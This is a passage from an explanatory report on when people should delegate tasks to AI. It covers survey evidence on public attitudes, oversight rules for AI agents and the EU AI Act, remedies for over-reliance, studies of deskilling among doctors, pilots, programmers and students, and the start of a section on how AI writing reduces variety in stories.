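Higher stakes raise *L*, and an easy way to undo a mistake lowers it. Tasks that are easy to check have a low *R* and a high *d*. The calculation leaves out the fourth criterion because it assumes that the person wants to save the time. It also assumes that whoever delegates the task bears the consequences of any mistakes.

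### An email, a eulogy, a loan and a novel

The tenant with the broken boiler wants to send an email confirming the plumber's visit on Thursday. Using AI saves her eight minutes, and she needs one minute to read the draft. If it makes a mistake 5% of the time, she catches four mistakes in five, and she loses half an hour when she misses one, she still saves nearly seven minutes on average. But if the email accepts her landlord's offer of compensation, and she would lose 50 hours to a missed mistake, she loses 30 minutes on average, which is more than AI saves her. Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish drafting an email, which is reversible, from sending it, which isn't. She could let an agent draft everything but have it ask her before sending anything that commits her.

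A eulogy has low financial stakes, and the family can easily check its names and dates. A mistake would be hard to put right, though, because the funeral happens only once. The fourth criterion matters most here. A daughter who spends an evening remembering her father may value that evening more than a good text, in which case the time AI saves her is a loss. But if she is too upset to write, or has never written a speech, she could tell a chatbot her memories and ask it to put them in order. She would still do the remembering, and it would be a mistake to forbid this because eulogies are classed as a human task.

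When a bank uses AI to decide on loans, it saves time, but most of the harm from a mistaken refusal falls on the applicant, who may lose the house she hoped to buy. A bank that considers only its own interests will therefore delegate more than she would want, so it matters who has the authority to decide what to delegate. Refusals are also unusually hard to check. The bank finds out when a borrower doesn't repay, but never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid. A loan officer can check that the AI read the applicant's income correctly, but not that its prediction about her was right. The bank could learn more by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants just below its cut-off, though it would lose some money. On these criteria, AI could collect the documents and approve clear cases, while someone with the time and authority to overrule it decides the refusals.

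A novelist can throw away anything AI writes, so the stakes stay low until she publishes. But she has no test for whether a chapter is good, and she may write mainly because she enjoys it. In *Assistance, Not Usurpation*, Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2026) propose that AI should suggest alternatives while the writer chooses among them, criticises and refines them, and makes the final decisions. They also want a record of what the AI contributed. Their case is partly another argument from AI's failings, since they hold that language models can't reliably produce surprising work because of how they are built. A drawback of their proposal is that a writer who picks one of five AI plots is still judging plots but no longer inventing them. A thriller writer with three books due this year might happily accept that, but someone who writes in the evenings for pleasure might be giving up the part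 she likes best.

### What people would hand over

From April to July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults with experience of AI how much they would delegate to it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and creative work. Each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area, which gave 2,601 ratings. Participants imagined an AI agent that could do the whole task and chose how much of it they would want the agent to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

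Most answers fell between the extremes, with people choosing "none" in 16% of cases and "the entire amount" in 15%. The average amount people wanted to delegate was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), lower for creative work (1.93), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51). People also disagreed about the same area. In personal finance, 17% of answers were for delegating the whole task and 19% were for delegating none of it.

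The survey distinguished how much of the work AI does (execution) from how far AI directs it (leadership). Participants rated how much they would want AI to lead if they worked with it, and the average was 2.65 out of 5. On another five-point scale, they trusted a team of people and AI (3.43) about as much as a human worker (3.41), and both more than an AI agent alone (3.02).

Trust in the AI agent predicted people's choices far better than anything else in the survey. With other factors held constant, each extra point of trust went with 0.47 points more delegation, while each extra point of worry that life would become less fulfilling went with only 0.08 points less. How much a task affected the long-term well-being of participants or people close to them made no clear difference. This seems to count against the stakes criterion as a description of how people decide. But the analysis may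 hide the effect of stakes if people trust AI less when a lot is at stake, because their trust ratings would already reflect much of that caution.

The researchers conclude that people often want AI to do much of a task while a person keeps oversight or the last word, but the evidence for this is weaker than their summary suggests. Some participants did say so, including one who wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the 2,156 written answers the researchers coded about how AI should do a task explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overruling it. The true share of people who want this is probably higher, because the question didn't ask about it. Asking people directly who should have the last word would settle this.

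Participants were also keener on AI than most Americans. About 54% used language models at least daily, more than double the share of US adults who told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots daily. And they were judging imaginary agents, so they never saw those agents make mistakes such as booking the wrong flight.

Larger surveys show that the public would accept some help from AI but is wary of handing over control. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 US adults in June 2025. In it, 73% would let AI help them at least a little with daily activities, but only 13% would let it help a lot. While 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, 13% felt they had a good deal. The share who wanted more control had risen from 55% to 61% in a year.

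Many respondents' views on using AI depended on the subject. Majorities wanted AI to play at least a small part in forecasting the weather (74%), looking for benefit fraud (70%) and identifying criminal suspects (61%). But majorities wanted it to have no part in advising people about their faith in God (73%), judging whether two people could fall in love (66%) or making decisions about governing the country (60%). The stakes alone can't explain this pattern, since a false accusation can ruin someone's life. Respondents may have imagined a detective checking the AI's suspects, but the question didn't specify who would decide.

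Support drops sharply without a human check. In YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot*, 65% of Americans said they definitely would not let AI fly their plane without human review or oversight, and 55% said the same about AI deciding whether to hire them. Even for the most popular task, negotiating the price of a major purchase, only 28% would definitely or probably let AI act alone.

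In June 2026, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). That was up from 37% in 2021, though nearly all of the rise had happened by 2023. People seem to worry more about others than about themselves. In 2025, 53% expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively. But when Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked respondents in February about their own creativity, 21% thought chatbots helped it and 11% thought they hurt it, while most of the rest didn't use them. A survey can't show whether AI does less damage than people fear or whether they don't notice the damage in themselves.

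### Rules for delegating to agents

Tomašev and colleagues turn their criteria into rules for AI agents, including those that delegate to other agents. Under the central rule, "contract-first decomposition", nobody should delegate a task unless someone can check the result. If the result is too subjective, complex or expensive to check, the agent should split the task into smaller parts until it has a test for each part. Before work starts, the parties also agree on who will monitor it and how often.

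Permissions depend on the stakes. An agent with a good record could have standing permission to do routine, reversible tasks. For something like changing a patient's treatment, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ends, and a person might have to approve it. If a reversible step fails, the system can give it to another agent, but it must stop or call a person if the failed step is irreversible and high-stakes.

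A further problem arises when agents hire other agents. Suppose the tenant's agent hires a second agent to compare plumbers, and the second hires a third to check the plumbers' reviews. Under these rules, least privilege applies at every handover, so the third agent never sees the tenant's bank details. Each agent that hires another also signs a report on it. The tenant doesn't have to watch the third agent, but she has to trust the second to check its work competently.

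Their paper describes a design but reports no test of the whole system. The researchers also accept that, for high-stakes work, the cost of checking could make a human worker cheaper than an AI one. Splitting tasks into checkable parts suits code and bookings much better than a eulogy. A program can confirm that the speech lasts five minutes and gets the dates right, but the daughter might still feel that it has nothing to do with her father. If people delegated only what they could test, they might also start to favour the tests over what they really wanted, much as Christiano feared.

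### Control that someone can answer for

Campaigners against autonomous weapons had demanded "meaningful human control", but nobody had defined it well. In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for such control over an automated system. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for the results.

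Suppose an applicant missed three payments because she was in hospital. If the bank's managers think illness should excuse missed payments but the system can't take it into account, the system fails the tracking condition. Even if a clerk approves each refusal, the system fails the tracing condition if nobody understands how it works. A system could also meet both conditions without anyone approving each decision.

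Tracking does not specify whose reasons a system should follow. The managers may care about profit, while the applicant cares about a fair hearing. A system that perfectly followed the managers' reasons could still treat her badly, so somebody outside the bank has to set the limits.

The European Union does this in its AI Act of 2024, which imposes special duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as assessing whether someone is creditworthy or selecting job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, which the Act names. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,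 authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

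The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already gives loan applicants some protection. It restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone, and where it allows them, people can usually demand that a human step in. In a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't always avoid the rule by having an employee sign the refusal.

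Article 14 gives overseers the power to reject an output, but they still have to notice that something is wrong. It also doesn't require a bank to keep enough loan officers to manage without the system, so a bank that can reverse a single decision may still be unable to stop using the system.

### Remedies that researchers have tried

"To Trust or to Think" (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's advice. In the study, 199 people chose ingredients that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation straight away. But participants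 gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most.

Steps that make professionals less reliant on AI can also lead them to reject good advice. In "Who Goes First?" (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The extra step did not slow them down, but it helps patients only if avoiding the AI's mistakes matters more than losing its good advice.

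A gentler approach is to change what the AI explains. Buçinca and colleagues later had an AI explain how its choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. In an experiment with 628 people, those who saw these explanations became better at deciding without AI than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with AI were no less accurate.

Tutoring modes, which give hints instead of answers, are meant to protect learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested one with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who had practised maths with an ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse on a later exam without AI than students who had practised without it. Those who had used the tutor did about as well as the students without AI, so it prevented most of the harm but didn't clearly improve learning. It also took teachers time to supply solutions and common mistakes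 for each problem.

In another trial, Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with well-taught classes for 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, felt more engaged, and spent a median of 49 minutes on the lesson, compared with 60 minutes in class. But the trial covered only two lessons, and it didn't compare the tutor with an ordinary chatbot, so it doesn't show how much the hints mattered.

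People don't always mind doing more themselves. Gallotta and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which users strongly preferred working with software and staying in control to having it do everything, especially for creative and exploratory tasks. Someone planning a story may enjoy the steps, while a dieter choosing an ingredient may just want the answer.

Regular practice without AI is the remedy with the least direct evidence. In the closest experiment, in 1996, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring an automated engine gauge, and at first they missed most of its failures. Some of them then ran the gauge by hand for only ten minutes in the middle of the 90-minute experiment. Afterwards they caught more failures than people who had left it automated throughout. But the study measured attention over an hour or so, so it can't show whether a lawyer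 who drafts one contract a month by hand still drafts well after five years. Rules like those Sinha proposes for lawyers and doctors would need much longer trials.

### When rivals delegate everything

The main objection to selective delegation is that competitors may delegate more. Like the haulage company that kept its manager's sign-off, a bank that pays people to review its refusals could lose business to one that doesn't. Each bank might dismiss its reviewers even if it would prefer that all banks kept theirs.

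Competition matters much less in some of the four cases than in others. People writing a eulogy or an amateur novel have no rivals to keep up with, but professional novelists do, because a competitor who delegates more can publish faster. The objection is strongest when checking takes a lot of work and the harm falls on someone else, as with loan refusals.

In those cases, careful companies need a rule that also binds their rivals. The AI Act partly provides this, since it applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU as well as to European ones. But lawmakers can come under the same competitive pressure as banks. The European Commission argued for the delay partly because technical standards were not ready, but it also presented the wider package as a way to reduce burdens on business. The delay gives credit scoring sixteen extra months but does not abandon the rule.

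Companies rarely discuss this pressure in public. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for mentions of 24 risks they had asked experts to rate. Almost none of the companies acknowledged "competitive dynamics", which the researchers define as racing to develop and use AI at the expense of safety. This is weak evidence about delegation, because a company can race without delegating everything and can worry about a risk without publishing it. Still, customers and regulators can't easily reward careful companies if they don't know which ones they are.

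Mandatory reporting might help with that. Saeri and colleagues point to the United Kingdom, where listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them publish the figures. A similar rule could make banks report how many AI refusals their staff review and how many they overturn. Banks would still have to pay reviewers, though, and could meet the rule by having staff quickly confirm every refusal. An overturn rate close to zero could mean that the AI is rarely wrong or that nobody is really checking, so regulators would need to test some of the refusals themselves.

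## Whether people lose skills they delegate

A bank that wants staff to check its AI's loan refusals needs people who can still judge a loan themselves. Such people may be harder to find if workers lose skills they delegate, an effect called deskilling. Researchers have looked for deskilling in doctors, pilots, programmers and students. Some studies find clear losses, some find none, and several find that people learn more with AI.

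### Three reasons for doing worse without AI

Suppose a hospital's AI system for reading scans breaks down, and three doctors make more mistakes that day. Anna read scans well ten years ago but has lost the skill through lack of practice. Ben trained with AI and never acquired it. Clara is as skilled as ever, but she is used to waiting for the system to mark suspicious spots and will be back to normal within a week. Only Anna and Ben have suffered deskilling.

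To find out whether skills fade, as Anna's did, a researcher has to measure people's unaided work before they get AI and again after long use. She also needs a similar group that worked without AI over the same period, because changes in patients and equipment can affect the results too. For cases like Ben's, the best design is a randomised trial in which some beginners learn with AI, others learn without it, and everyone later takes the same test without AI. To recognise a case like Clara's, the researcher has to keep testing people after she removes the AI to see whether they recover.

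Comparing someone's work with and without AI shows only how much the tool helps. An accountant is slower without a spreadsheet but may be as good at arithmetic as ever. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) makes the same point about students, whose work can improve with a chatbot while they learn little that lasts.

### Doctors who already had the skill

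During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The data are compatible with a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the study as the only direct evidence it found of doctors losing skill after using AI.

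Every centre in the comparison introduced AI, so a seasonal change or a change in the patients could explain some of the fall. Once the doctors had the software, they used it for only some patients, and those they examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded, but they could not adjust for any unrecorded ones. Each doctor also contributed only about 40 examinations to each period.

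A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill among doctors who used AI for colonoscopies and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate was hardly better after using AI than before, so they had not lost skill but had not clearly gained any either.

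Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear after people stop using AI. But doctors at a hospital that uses AI for most patients would never get the break they need to recover.

The Norwegian trial is also too small to rule out a lasting loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors would normally have improved during the trial, so their steady results could mean that they learned more slowly than usual. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

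Trainees may even benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI detection did better in later colonoscopies. With so few doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

### Pilots and drivers

Airliners have flown mostly on autopilot for decades, so aviation has a longer record of delegation. In "Flying the Needles" (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land only a few times a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. The study compared different pilots at one point in time, so it doesn't show that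 any individual got worse. Long-haul pilots also lack practice partly because their flights are long, not just because they use the autopilot.

Delegation may weaken thinking skills more than manual ones. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that most could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

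Drivers who rely on satellite navigation may get worse at finding their own way. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 drivers and found that those with more lifetime GPS use did worse when they had to navigate without it. Thirteen of them returned three years later, and those who had used GPS most in the meantime had declined most. Retesting the same people is the right way to study whether a skill fades, but 13 people is a very small sample, and they chose how much to use GPS.

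The older evidence therefore makes it plausible that skills fade when people stop practising them, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens with AI. AI may leave people with much less to practise than an autopilot does, or much more if they use it to explain things.

### Learning with an assistant

Beginners are easier to study than experts because researchers can randomly decide who learns with AI. In the Turkish school trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), teachers reviewed a topic, students practised it with or without AI, and everyone then took an exam alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who used the ordinary chatbot, based on GPT-4, scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam.

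The tutoring version prevented most of this harm, but its hints may not be the only reason. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong, so students using the ordinary one may have learned some of its mistakes. Because the exam came right after practice, the trial shows that students learned less in those lessons, but not how much of the gap remained months later.

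*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study by researchers connected with Anthropic, found similar results for working programmers. The researchers recruited 52 programmers who had never used a particular code library (a collection of ready-made functions) and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The paper reports the score difference as 17%, though 4.15 is closer to 15% of 27.

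The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice. This matters because people need that skill to check AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group. People who had the assistant write or repair most of their code averaged below 40% on the quiz. Those who asked it to explain concepts, or asked questions about code it had written, averaged 65% or more. The two people who had the assistant write code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. But only two to seven people used the assistant in each of these ways, and they chose how to use it, so the more curious programmers may have asked better questions.

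The quiz came right after the tasks. The programmers earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to understand the library than an engineer who expects to use it for years. In early trial runs on another recruitment website, 25 to 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers switched websites and recorded people's screens.

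Even a few minutes with AI can make people do worse without it afterward. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning for the last three. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% in the other group, and skipped more of them.

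That comparison was unfair to AI because the researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and AI could help weak participants reach that threshold. A second experiment with 667 people therefore tested everyone before making AI available. The gap shrank, with people who had used AI solving 71% of the final problems and those who had not solving 77%. The difference in how many problems people skipped could have been due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI.

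The result mainly shows what people lose by missing a warm-up, since adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes. The group without AI had just practised 11 problems on their own, while the AI group had mostly watched a machine solve them. The AI group might well have caught up after a few more problems, but the experiment ended before anyone could check. Missing that practice every day for years would be more worrying.

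### Trials in which people learned more

In other trials, people learned more with AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who had not. That difference is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 61st percentile. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead.

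Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. Most users asked the chatbot to explain things, and only 9% used it purely to do the work for them. This group handed in much better essays than students without AI, but their advantage was gone when they wrote alone a week later. Students who had used AI mainly for explanations still scored higher on this later test, though that difference could be due to chance.

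Students chose how to use AI, so stronger students might have chosen the better way. Contractor and Reyes also looked at six experiments that steered randomly chosen learners towards using AI for understanding instead of answers. In four of them, including the Turkish trial, the steered learners did better on later tests. In another, a specially designed tutor worked no better than ChatGPT. In the last, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. Most of this evidence supports the idea that asking for explanations improves learning, but telling people to do so isn't always enough.

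Across 14 earlier studies, Contractor and Reyes estimate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those studies tested AI adapted for teaching, so this average doesn't cancel out the Turkish result. In programming, *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combined ten studies and found a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, but the true average could be anywhere from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Some of those ten studies let students keep using AI in the final test, so those tests measured how well students performed with the tool.

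One of the larger trials ran for eight weeks in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Some of the classes used a guided version of Google's Gemini in half their weekly lessons, and their students scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others on a final test taken without AI. But eight weeks is short compared with a school career, and the lessons took place in a classroom, where a teacher could notice a student who only copied answers.

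Adults at work have also sometimes kept part of the benefit of AI when working without it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which people diagnosed a problem with or without AI, then answered questions about it without AI. The researchers found no sign that using AI had made people's answers worse, and less educated participants did slightly better after using it. But the questions concerned the task they had just finished, so they tested what people remembered rather than whether they could solve a new problem. In another study that Contractor and Reyes cite, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers already knew enough to learn from its drafts.

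### When students can finish early

All the Middlebury students had the same 35 minutes, and most used nearly all of them. At home, a student who gets the answers from AI in five minutes can stop. Trials that fix the time therefore leave out one of the main ways AI could reduce learning, which is by leading students to spend less time studying.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for this effect in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students have to solve by moving points and lines on the screen. If AI use was changing how students studied, the records for the two kinds of problem should have diverged after ChatGPT appeared.

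By 2025, American college students were spending about 27% less time on word problems relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds, who probably have less access to chatbots. On placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised, so they had not simply become better at solving them.

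The researchers also looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions on supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. If students used to get 70% of such questions right, that would lower their score to about 64%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, as expected if students were getting answers from AI.

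This is the best evidence so far that ordinary AI use has reduced what students learn, but it is indirect. The records don't show which students used AI, and the result on supervised tests is only just statistically significant. The conclusion also rests on the assumption that nothing except AI made word problems harder for students than graph problems. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the company that sells ALEKS.

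The college records and the Middlebury trial could both be right. In the trial, AI added about 27% to what students gained from a single session. If students learned 27% more per minute but studied for 27% less time, they would learn about 7% less overall (1.27 × 0.73 = 0.93). These numbers come from different students and subjects, so the calculation only illustrates how AI can speed up learning and still leave people knowing less, because it also lets them stop sooner.

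Competitive programmers show a similar split between users. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 members of Codeforces, a website where people practise for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary members, those who practised in a way the researchers link to AI use improved more slowly. This was not true of members who had qualified for the leading student competitions, where AI is banned. People who used AI to avoid practice may never have qualified, or stronger programmers may have been better at learning from AI. Because the study only observed people's choices, it can't separate these explanations.

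### Brain activity while writing

"Your Brain on ChatGPT" (2025), a study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew wide public attention. Over four months, 54 people in three groups of 18 wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool. Each group wrote in three sessions while sensors on their heads recorded electrical activity in the brain. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt least that their essays were their own and had the most trouble quoting from them. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without any tool and those who had written without one used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connections, which the researchers took as a sign of "cognitive debt".

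In *Comment on*, a critique of the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue that the study needed about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also found it unclear how the researchers had guarded against false alarms when running up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of sensors. At the usual threshold, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if ChatGPT had no effect.

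The critique also questions what the results mean. The study counted a connection as "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections didn't necessarily have less brain activity overall. Weaker connections might also reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who used no tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more delegation always means more cognitive debt.

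A larger version of the study would still be weak evidence about deskilling unless it measured skill. People can't be expected to quote sentences they didn't write. The fourth session came closer to measuring skill, because some participants had to write without AI after months of using it. But they were returning to topics they had written about before, and no comparison group wrote alone for a fourth time. To find out whether ChatGPT had made them worse writers, the researchers would have had to give new topics to them and to people who had always written alone, and compare the quality of the essays each group wrote without help.

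### Surveys of critical thinking

Headlines claiming that AI makes people stupid often rely on surveys. One of the best known, by Michael Gerlich (2025), found that among 666 people, those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. *PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a tool to help people reflect on their AI use, notes that cognitive offloading (handing off mental work) statistically accounted for part of this link.

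AI use might have weakened these people's thinking, or people who dislike thinking hard may be keener to let AI do it. Something else, such as age or education, may also affect both AI use and thinking. The result about offloading doesn't show which explanation is right, because people who avoid mental effort would use more AI, offload more and score lower even if AI had never changed them. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but not for every difference between heavy and light users. Random assignment avoids this problem because it makes the groups similar on average before anyone uses AI.

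People are also poor judges of how AI affects them. Middlebury students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their scores on the second test by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. *The generative paradox* (2026) cites two experiments in which 698 people answered logic problems better with AI but greatly overestimated how well they had done. If people misjudge how AI affects a single test score, their reports of how it has changed their thinking over several years deserve little weight.

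### When a lost skill matters

Losing the same skill can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another, depending on what happens when the machine fails. Few drivers need to navigate by the stars. If satellite navigation takes a driver to the wrong street, she will notice when she arrives and can ask someone the way. The crew of a warship that loses its satellite signal in a battle may have no such help.

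It also depends on whether anyone would notice the failure. A doctor who misses an adenoma sees nothing wrong that day, and her patient may not find out for years. If AI misses one, only her own skill can catch it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who supervise AI agents generally face this problem, because relying on the agents weakens the knowledge they need to catch mistakes. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called a similar problem in factories and cockpits an "irony of automation".

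The harm from losing the skill of catching AI's mistakes depends on the stakes, as the tenant's emails show. In the earlier example, AI made a mistake in 5% of her emails, and she caught four mistakes in five. Suppose years of delegation left her catching only one in five. For a routine email about the plumber, where a missed mistake wastes half an hour, AI would still save her nearly six minutes on average. For the email accepting compensation, where a missed mistake wastes 50 hours, her average loss from missed mistakes would rise from 30 minutes to two hours, so she still needs to be able to catch errors in emails like that one.

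People can sometimes check work they couldn't do themselves. Most readers can tell that a letter is confusing even if they couldn't write a better one, and an employer can check a calculation with a second program. But when checking something requires understanding how it works, the skills of checking and doing are hard to separate. Many of the programmers who let AI write their code finished the tasks but then could not find the errors in similar code, so a company could not rely on them as reviewers.

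Some skills are also steps towards others. A student who never learns to manipulate fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a good calculator. Similarly, in some professions juniors learn by doing routine work that they later supervise. An experienced lawyer who delegates her drafts to AI may lose a little skill, but she could probably recover it with practice. A junior colleague who has never drafted a contract alone would have to learn from the beginning.

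Employers could easily miss this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data on AI use at work mostly record what people produce with the skills they already have, while controlled studies that measure learning are too small to cover whole professions. It does not claim that AI is already eroding learning widely. But a law firm that tracked only finished contracts would see its juniors getting faster every year, and might not find out what they had failed to learn until its senior partners retired.

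## What machine writing does to language, stories and opinion

A senior partner who reads one contract at a time can judge whether it is good, but she may not notice that all her juniors now write much the same contract. Researchers have looked for this sameness in stories, essays and metaphors. They have also tested whether AI writing tools change their users' opinions, whether readers object to AI writing, and whether AI models get worse when they are trained on other models' text.

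### How researchers measure variety

To compare texts, researchers usually convert each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They treat each list as an arrow (a vector) and measure the angle between two arrows with cosine similarity:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose each list had only two numbers, one for how much a story is about the sea and one for how much it is about family. Two sea stories at (4, 1) and (3, 1) would have a similarity of 0.997. The first sea story and a family story at (1, 4) would have a similarity of 0.47. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and none of them has such a simple meaning.

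A high average similarity score indicates that a group of texts has little variety. But any two letters about a broken boiler resemble each other, so the score means little unless researchers compare it with the score for texts that people wrote for the same task without AI. Scores based on embeddings also mix similarities in subject, style and plot. *Echoes in AI* (2025) therefore proposes a separate score for how unusual each part of a story's plot is.

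### Short stories from AI ideas

The first clear result came from Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked without AI, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

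Access to five AI ideas raised a story's ratings by 8% for novelty and 9% for usefulness, a measure that included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing. But the stories in both AI groups were more alike than those written without AI. Access to one AI idea raised a story's similarity to the rest of its group by 0.87 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

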